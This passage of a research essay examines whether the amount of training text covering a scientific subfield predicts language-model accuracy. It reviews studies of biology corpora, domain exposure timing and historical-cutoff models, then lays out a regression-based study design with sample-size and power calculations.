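Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *TheBioCollection*, turned databases of molecules, proteins, genes and cells into 52.6 billion tokens of text and exercises. They trained a model on these along with general web text and scientific papers, and its average score on 18 biology tasks rose from 0.223 to 0.499. They also ran the control that the fusion study lacked, training the same starting model on only the web text and papers. The table shows some of the results.

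| Task | Starting model | After papers and web text | With the collection as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 tasks | 0.223 | 0.385 | 0.499 |
| Designing a protein that binds to a target | 0.234 | 0.297 | 0.645 |
| Locating features in DNA | 0.134 | 0.208 | 0.516 |
| Recognising cell types | 0.470 | 0.550 | 0.580 |
| Predicting how gene activity responds to a change | 0.015 | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| Two-step questions that link different areas | 0.313 | 0.493 | 0.507 |

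More than half of the total gain (0.162 of 0.276) came without the collection. The papers included about 54 billion tokens from PubMed and two preprint servers, and the starting model's developers had excluded biological corpora from its pretraining. This is good evidence that ordinary scientific text improves accuracy in a field barely covered in a model's training data, although the web text and the extra training may also have contributed.

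Some of the early gain seems to come from learning the answer format, though. The gene activity task asks whether given genes become more or less active, and the starting model's score of 0.015 is far worse than guessing should produce. The model probably failed to answer in the required form at first.

The collection itself helped most on tasks that resembled its own exercises. It contained 12 million exercises on how proteins bind, for example, and the DNA questions on the test required answers in the same layout as the training exercises. The model had practised these tasks but had not memorised the answers, because Seo and colleagues kept the test items out of the training data. Most specialist exams don't resemble their subfield's training text this closely.

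The two-step questions, which require linking facts, are the closest of these tests to a specialist exam. The model answered 76 of 150 correctly with the collection (0.507) and 74 without it (0.493). Once the model had read the papers, the collection made no detectable difference on these questions.

### Early or late

How much a model learns from a subfield's text also depends on when in training the text is used. In March 2026, researchers compared two ways of using 300 million tokens of specialised text to train models with 1 billion parameters. Some models were pretrained on 200 billion tokens of general text and trained on the specialised text only in fine-tuning. For others, the specialised text made up 1% to 5% of pretraining from the start, and the same fine-tuning followed. At 5%, the models had trained on each specialised document about 33 times before fine-tuning began.

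Models that were given a domain's text early predicted new text from that domain with less error. The reduction was 2.0% for written music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Models without the early text needed 1.4 times as much pretraining to match even the small improvement in chemistry. Accuracy on related exam questions rose by up to 6 points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. Learning a domain's notation and style can lower prediction error as much as learning its facts, so the exam results are better evidence that the models had learned something useful.

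Early exposure helped more when the general text covered the domain poorly. In English-to-Japanese translation, the advantage of seeing translations early grew from about 2% to 5% as the researchers cut the share of Japanese in the general text from 10% to 0.1%. This suggests that the fusion team, which added its papers to a finished model, may have benefited less from them than a developer who included the same papers from the start.

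For a very small subfield, repeating the text may not work. With only 3 million tokens of music, about as much text as 400 scientific papers, long training runs overfitted to the repeated passages, and starting the repetition early could make the final model worse.

### Stopping the clock in 1911

A date cutoff removes all later text from the training data. In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed using one to test for artificial general intelligence. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed a similar test based on rediscovering known breakthroughs.

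Asking a historical model to derive general relativity is useful for the coverage question because its training text excludes the answer by design. Success would be a major exception to premise 3. Failure would be harder to interpret, because general relativity draws on specialised work. The mathematics behind it, tensor calculus, appeared in a paper in French in 1900, and Einstein's first paper linking gravity with acceleration appeared in German in 1907. Developers of historical models have mostly used English text. A model trained on neither paper might fail because its corpus barely covered the subfield, however well it could reason.

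There are already several models trained on historical text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of that text comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13% comes from a collection of scientific papers. They compared it with other models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing gets about 25%:

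| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Models that barely beat guessing on school science will not derive general relativity, so nobody has seriously run that test yet. GPT-2 XL did better than TypewriterLM on the easier questions with about a fifth of the parameters.

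Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a modern twin of their model with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on web text. Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge. About half of the gap disappeared when the researchers dropped questions that would make no sense to somebody in 1930, so missing discoveries don't explain the whole gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

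Part of the remaining half probably comes from bad transcription. Computers transcribed the old pages from scans, and a model learned only 30% as efficiently from the raw output as from text typed by humans. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues also suspect that old books cover a different mix of subjects. A date cutoff is therefore a poor version of the fair comparison described above, because it changes the text's quality, style and topics along with its facts.

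These models can do a little with subjects missing from their training text. The same team gave several example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, to models trained on pre-1931 text and asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each. The models did far worse than matching models trained on modern text, but they improved slowly with size. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

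Physics has been harder. The Chinese newspaper 科技日报 reported in September 2026 that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, had trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons, but it usually failed and mainly imitated the phrasing of old physics books.

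In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that the obstacle is more fundamental than scale. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions, because there was too little data in 1915 to suggest them. If so, better coverage would not help. But the line between working out consequences and coming up with assumptions is getting harder to draw. In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 科技日报, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions. The system also relied on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

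Any success by a historical model could be due to leakage of later text. Talkie can give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, despite a cutoff at the end of 1930. Later information can enter the training data through modern introductions, library stamps and wrong dates in old books, and fine-tuning can add more. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to grade talkie's answers and to chat with it, and after this training an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting the answers in their fine-tuning data to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". They also measured how improbable each model rated descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models rated events after their cutoffs as less probable, while a modern model's ratings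 were about the same throughout. That check would detect a corpus full of later text, but it could easily miss a single page that explains general relativity.

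## Designing a study of coverage and accuracy

Few small teams can afford to pretrain models with and without a subfield's text. A cheaper approach is to take an existing model whose training text is public, count how much of that text covers each subfield, and compare the model's accuracy across many subfields. This gives weaker evidence about cause than a training experiment, but it can include far more subfields.

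### Choosing a model

The study needs a model that has an open training corpus and can answer a fair share of specialist questions. The base models described in *Olmo 3* (2025) are good candidates. They have 7 and 32 billion parameters and were pretrained on a 5.9-trillion-token mix that includes web pages and academic PDFs. Testing both sizes shows whether a larger model depends less on coverage.

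Searching a large training corpus takes a lot of storage. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) needed a 326-gigabyte index for 171 gigabytes of text. At about four bytes per token, the Olmo 3 mix is roughly 24 terabytes, so the same kind of index would take about 45 terabytes. Xu and colleagues' compressed index would take about 11 terabytes.

A team without that storage could use nanochat, the family of small models that Gu and colleagues tested, but those models may be too weak. The smallest, with 561 million parameters, gave the exact answer to fewer than 1% of general-knowledge questions, and to fewer than 3% even when given a passage from the corpus that contained the answer. If a model gets almost every question wrong, a study can't detect an effect of coverage from its scores.

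### Choosing subfields and writing questions

The team starts with a long list of subfields from a catalogue such as OpenAlex and estimates how many corpus documents each one has. It sorts the subfields into bands by document count (1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000 and so on) and draws the same number of subfields at random from each band. It does this before testing any model, so nobody can favour subfields where models are known to struggle.

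In each subfield, specialists write ten questions in five matched pairs, each pair built on a single fact. One polymer pair could use the measured growth of melt viscosity with chain length:

- **Lookup.** With roughly what power of chain length does the viscosity of a melt of long chains grow in experiments? (About 3.4.)
- **Derivation.** One melt's chains are three times as long as another's. How many times as viscous is it? (About 42, since 3 to the power 3.4 is 42.)

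If a model answers the lookup question but not the derivation question, a missing fact probably didn't cause the failure. The two questions go into separate conversations so that neither reveals the answer to the other.

The facts should come from the same kind of source for every subfield, such as randomly chosen pages of recent review articles, because the choice of facts can change a score more than the choice of model does. The answer format should also be the same for every subfield. Sehwag and colleagues found that accuracy was generally lower on free-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones, and lower still when the answer was a number. Question writers shouldn't see any model's answers, and nobody should drop a question because models get it right.

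### Tests built without experts

Writing questions is slow, but software may be able to do it. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, built tests directly from research papers. Their program extracts about 300 keywords from a field's abstracts, finds sentences in the full papers that relate to each keyword, and cuts each sentence off just before a technical term. For example, a sentence about infectious disease in "highly coupled" populations stops before "metapopulation". The score is how high the model ranks the right term among all possible next tokens.

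In artificial intelligence, the average ranks of six models on this test correlated at 0.99 with their ranks on 281 items that the researchers took by hand from a textbook. This shows that the test can compare models within one field, but not that a score in polymer physics means the same as a score in geochemistry, where the terms may be harder to predict from context. The test also measures only whether a model can complete a term, not whether it can derive a result. An automatic test is therefore a useful supplement for subfields where the team can't find writers, but not a replacement for the matched pairs.

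### Measuring difficulty on people

The study needs a measure of each question's difficulty that doesn't depend on coverage. Models can't provide it, since a question may be hard for them because its fact is rare in training text.

Asking models to guess how hard people would find a question doesn't work well either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the guesses of more than 20 models with results from real exam-takers. The average rank correlation was 0.28, and only 0.13 on medical licensing questions, the most knowledge-heavy of the four exams. The models' own errors matched human difficulty even less. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which studied a Brazilian national exam, concludes that models can help screen questions but are not yet reliable judges of difficulty.

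The team recruits specialists who did not write the questions, perhaps five per subfield, and records the share who get each question wrong. This measure is rough, because if half of all specialists would miss a question, the share in a sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Li, Chen and colleagues used medical exam data from more than 300 students per question, which is more than a small team could recruit.

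Specialists in one subfield may also be better than those in another. Asking all of them the same ten general science questions would help put their results on a common scale.

On lookup questions, human difficulty partly measures exposure, because people, like language models, remember facts they have read often. Controlling for difficulty can therefore remove some of the effect the study is looking for, so the team should report lookup results both with and without the control. For derivations, the team can avoid this problem by giving the specialists the necessary facts, so that their errors reflect their reasoning.

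### Counting facts and subfields separately

The team can count a fact's exposure by adapting the method of Gu and colleagues. Their program retrieves the 100 documents that best match a question, keeps those that contain the answer, and has a language model check that each passage actually answers the question. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this check reduced the share of questions with at least one matching document from 73.9% to 66.2%.

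The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on facts with more than 50 verified documents as on facts with 1 to 5. A search that stops at 100 documents can't distinguish a fact stated 100 times from one stated 10,000 times, so the study should retrieve many more. It should also check that each document states the fact, especially for measured values, because a number such as 3.4 appears in many unrelated documents. A person should recheck a sample of the results.

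A subfield's text volume is separate from exposure and much easier to measure. Sorting a random 1% of the corpus by topic is enough to estimate volume for all but the smallest subfields. Measuring exposure requires the full corpus, because a 1% sample would miss most rare facts.

### Three versions of each question

The model answers every question closed-book. It also answers each derivation question with the necessary facts supplied, and an altered version that has a different answer. For example, the altered viscosity question might make the chains five times as long instead of three times.

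The model should answer each version several times, because its answers vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the test includes. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, because that changes the behaviour under study.

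### The regression

The main analysis fits one equation to all the closed-book answers:

logit P(correct) = *a*ₘ + *b* · log₁₀(1 + *c*_q) + *g* · log₁₀(1 + *C*_s) + *d* · *h*_q + *u*_s + *v*_q

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). It is 0 when the probability is 50%. Modeling the logit of accuracy keeps the predicted accuracy between 0 and 100%.

| Symbol | Meaning |
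|---|---|
| *a*ₘ | The general level of model *m* |
| *c*_q | Corpus documents that state the fact question *q* needs (the rarest fact, if it needs several) |
| *C*_s | Corpus documents about subfield *s* |
| *h*_q | Share of specialists who got question *q* wrong |
| *b*, *g*, *d* | The effects of exposure, volume and difficulty, which the regression estimates |
| *u*_s | How much easier or harder subfield *s* is than the rest of the equation predicts |
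| *v*_q | The same for question *q* |

The last two terms are random effects. The regression treats them as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the widths of those distributions. It can separate *v*_q from chance only if each question has several answers, from different models or repeated attempts.

If *b* is 0.4, a tenfold increase in exposure multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. This raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to 93%. In the middle of the range, this is about the slope Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia.

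A positive *b* supports the fact-level version of the hypothesis. The coefficient *g* measures whether a subfield's volume helps when exposure to the needed fact is the same, perhaps because the model has learned the field's vocabulary or related facts. The subfield-level version is only that models do worse in areas with little text, and rarer facts could be the reason. To test that version, the team also fits the equation without *c*_q, where volume could have a clear effect even if *g* is zero in the full equation.

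Derivations should depend on exposure less than lookups do, so the team fits the two kinds separately.

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) used a similar equation for languages instead of subfields. They tested models on school maths problems in 15 languages and measured each language's coverage by its number of web pages. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of that number raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.77.

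Their design had the great advantage of posing the same problem in every language. A polymer question can't be translated into a geochemistry question, so a study of subfields has to rely on how difficult the questions are for people instead.

Enevoldsen and colleagues included a random effect for each pairing of model and language. The language features they measured explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models departed from the general pattern. A study with several models should likewise include a random effect for each pairing of model and subfield.

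### Why exposure and volume are hard to separate

Suppose that in every subfield with ten times as much text, each fact appears ten times as often. Then an equation with *b* = 0.4 and *g* = 0 predicts the same differences between subfield averages as one with *b* = 0 and *g* = 0.4. In real data the two counts won't be exactly proportional, but they will probably correlate. *Orthogonalization of Regressors in fMRI Models*, a paper on brain-scan statistics, explains that correlated predictors don't bias the estimates but make them highly variable, so the estimate of either *b* or *g* may be much too large or too small.

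Comparing facts within a subfield gives information about *b* alone, because two polymer facts, for example, share the same *C*_s even when their exposures differ. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* sets out a formula that splits a predictor into each group's average and each item's distance from that average, with a separate slope for each part. The slope for the distance comes only from comparisons between facts in the same subfield, which makes it the cleanest test of the fact-level version. The team should also include some subfields that break the usual pattern, such as small ones whose papers keep restating the same basics.

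Counting errors cause a worse problem, because they can make volume seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose the true *b* is 0.5 and the true *g* is 0. Both true log counts have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.7, and the measured log fact counts contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary regression would estimate *b* at about 0.34 and *g* at about 0.12. It would attribute part of the effect of exposure to volume, because volume is correlated with the true exposure and the fact counts measure that exposure imperfectly. The team can estimate its counting error from the hand-checked sample and calculate how large a false *g* it would produce. Only a *g* well above that value is evidence that volume itself matters.

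### How many subfields, and how many questions in each

Questions from the same subfield are not independent. If a model is unusually weak in polymer physics, the fiftieth polymer question mostly repeats what the first forty-nine showed. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (every question in a subfield gets the same result). With *n* questions in each subfield, the design effect is

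1 + (*n* − 1)ρ,

and dividing the total number of questions by it gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information.

I take ρ to be 0.1, which means that subfield accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the logit scale. If the average subfield has an accuracy of 50%, most others would fall between 35% and 65%. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values of ρ in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. Some language-model tests have higher values. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, tripled after he allowed for clustering, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.5. But questions about one passage probably overlap much more than questions about one subfield.

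Forty subfields with 50 questions each have a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 2,000 questions are worth about 339 independent ones. Two hundred subfields with 10 questions each have a design effect of 1.9, and the same number of questions is worth about 1,053. The table shows how 2,000 questions fare in other arrangements:

| Subfields | Questions in each | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 |
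|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 336 | 183 | 96 |
| 40 | 50 | 580 | 339 | 185 |
| 100 | 20 | 1,026 | 690 | 417 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,379 | 1,053 | 714 |

Adding questions to the same 40 subfields soon adds little information. A test with 500 questions in each, 20,000 in all, would give as much information as 393 independent questions, and adding more could never raise that above 400. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* describes the same limit in medical studies. The forecasting test by Wu and colleagues has 4,128 multiple-choice questions in only nine research areas, with between 58 and 1,058 in each. For comparing areas, these give as much information as about 87 independent questions, according to the formula for groups of unequal size in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*.

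These figures apply to *g* and any other comparison between subfields, but not to the part of *b* that comes from comparing facts within a subfield, for which nearly all 2,000 questions count.

The number of subfields affects how small an effect the study could detect. Suppose the log₁₀ volumes of the subfields have a standard deviation of 1 and accuracy is around 50%. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 7.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in volume with 40 subfields, or 4.3 points with 200. Both figures ignore the correlation with exposure, so the actual detectable effects would be larger.

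Small groups of questions take more time than the table suggests because the team must recruit experts for each subfield. If each question takes an hour of expert time and recruiting for each subfield takes another ten hours, 40 subfields of 50 questions take 2,400 hours. In the same time, a team could cover 120 subfields with 10 questions each, which is equivalent to 632 independent questions instead of 339. The most efficient group size is the square root of (10 × 0.9/0.1), or about 9.5 questions. In half the time, a team could cover 60 subfields with 10 questions each, equivalent to 316 independent questions, nearly as many as the 339 from 40 subfields of 50.

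Group size has a lower limit. Moineddin, Matheson and Glazier (2007), in *A simulation study of sample size for multilevel logistic regression models*, recommend at least 50 groups of 50. With 30 groups of 5 and a low ρ, only 56% of their regressions produced an answer. Their results suggest that many of these failures came from having too few groups. With 100 groups of 5, at least 87% produced an answer, and the average error in the slope for a group-level predictor was 0.5% or less. The spread of the group effects was still badly overestimated when ρ was low.

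Two hundred subfields with 10 questions each should therefore be enough to estimate *g*, even with lookups and derivations fitted separately. But the design effect is only an approximation for this kind of regression. *The relationship between statistical power and predictor distribution in multilevel logistic regression* notes that researchers have to determine sample size by simulation. The team would simulate data with a known *b* and *g*, fit the equation, and repeat this a thousand times, counting how often they detect the effect.

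Clustered standard errors are a simple check on the final results. They account for correlation between scores within each subfield by adding a term to the usual variance. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates them from a table of individual answers.

### Testing whether supplied facts close the gap

For the derivations, the team adds the open-book answers and two more terms to the equation:

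*e* · *F* + *f* · *F* · log₁₀(1 + *c*_q),

where *F* is 1 if the prompt supplied the facts and 0 if it did not. The slope for exposure is *b* in the closed-book version and *b* + *f* with the facts supplied. If rare facts are the problem, *f* should be negative and *b* + *f* should be close to zero.

*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) used this kind of term to study how well models handle grammar in sentences with rare words. Log-odds were 1.52 lower for low-frequency items than for high-frequency ones. Letting the model retrieve stored examples raised the log-odds by 0.52 more for low-frequency items, which closed about a third of the gap. A similar partial result is quite likely for scientific subfields, so the team should decide beforehand how much of the gap has to close to count as a success.

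### Predictions and what each outcome would mean

Before running any model, the team publishes a dated record of its rules for selecting questions, the equation and its predictions. Reasonable predictions would be that *b* is at least 0.2 for lookups and less than half as large for derivations, and that supplying facts at least halves the slope for derivations. Publishing these thresholds in advance prevents anyone from later describing a tiny effect as a success.

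| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| On lookups, accuracy rises with exposure within subfields | Supports the fact-level version |
| Accuracy rises with volume, but the effect disappears once the equation includes exposure | Supports the subfield-level version, with rarer facts as the likely reason |
| Volume still matters after the equation includes exposure, by more than counting errors could produce | A subfield's text helps in some other way, such as teaching related facts |
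| The gap on derivations closes when the prompt supplies the facts | The models could reason about the subfield but lacked the facts |
| The gap persists with the facts supplied | Missing facts are not the main cause. Check for harder derivations, wrong answer keys and refusals |
| The gap vanishes once the equation includes human difficulty | For derivations, the questions were simply harder. For lookups the result is ambiguous, because people also forget rare facts |
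| Accuracy falls on altered questions, mostly in well-covered subfields | Stored answers inflated those subfields' scores |
| No link with volume, and a narrow confidence interval | Coverage has at most a small effect on these models and questions |
| No link with volume, and a wide confidence interval | The study was too small to tell |

The width of the interval determines which of the last two rows applies. With 200 subfields of 10 questions each, the 95% interval extends about 3 points either side of the estimated slope, so an estimate of zero would rule out an effect of 5 points per tenfold increase in coverage. With 40 subfields of 50 questions each, the interval extends 5.3 points either side, so an estimate of zero would not rule out that effect.

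The team should also test how accurately coverage predicts a subfield's score, because a scientist deciding whether to trust a model needs to know the typical prediction error more than whether the slope is statistically significant. To do this, the team leaves out one subfield, fits the equation to the others, predicts the missing subfield's score from its coverage, and repeats this for each subfield. Enevoldsen and colleagues did this with languages and predicted a model's accuracy in an unseen language to within 6 percentage points on average, an error 39% smaller than that of a simple guess based on averages.

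### A reduced version for closed models

A study of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra has to replace *c*_q and *C*_s with publicly available counts. The number of pages in a searchable web crawl that state the fact can serve as a proxy for exposure, and the number of papers in OpenAlex as a proxy for volume.

A smaller design is enough, with 10 questions in each of 60 subfields, one or two models, and web search switched off. Half the questions are derivations, each written in three versions, and half are lookups, each written in one. With four attempts at each version, each model gives 4,800 answers. The team records refusals separately. It also withholds some questions, because a company could train later models on the prompts it receives.

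Public figures on training data can be badly misleading about a particular model. Enevoldsen and colleagues used the same web page counts for every model, although some developers had deliberately included far more non-English text than others. OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is about 90% English, did 42 points better in English than in other languages on average. Apertus, whose pretraining data is about 40% non-English, did 21 points worse in English. The shared page counts could not explain this difference. The two model families also differ in other ways, so the language mix may not be the only cause.

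To find out how much using public figures instead of real training-data counts changes the estimated slope of accuracy against coverage, the team can first test an open model on the same questions and estimate the slope both ways. If the slope is 8 points with the real counts and 4 with the public figures, the slope estimated for a closed model is probably also about half its true value, provided the two models' corpora are roughly similar.

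The supplied-facts comparison is the strongest part of the closed-model version because it needs no training-data counts. If an accuracy gap between two subfields closes when the prompt contains the facts, the model was missing those facts or could not recall them. The comparison can't show that thin coverage caused the gap.

A scientist who only wants to know how far to trust a closed model in one subfield may learn more from a small direct test than from any estimate of coverage. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added results from 10 problem templates in the new language, their average prediction error fell from 6.0 to 4.2 points.
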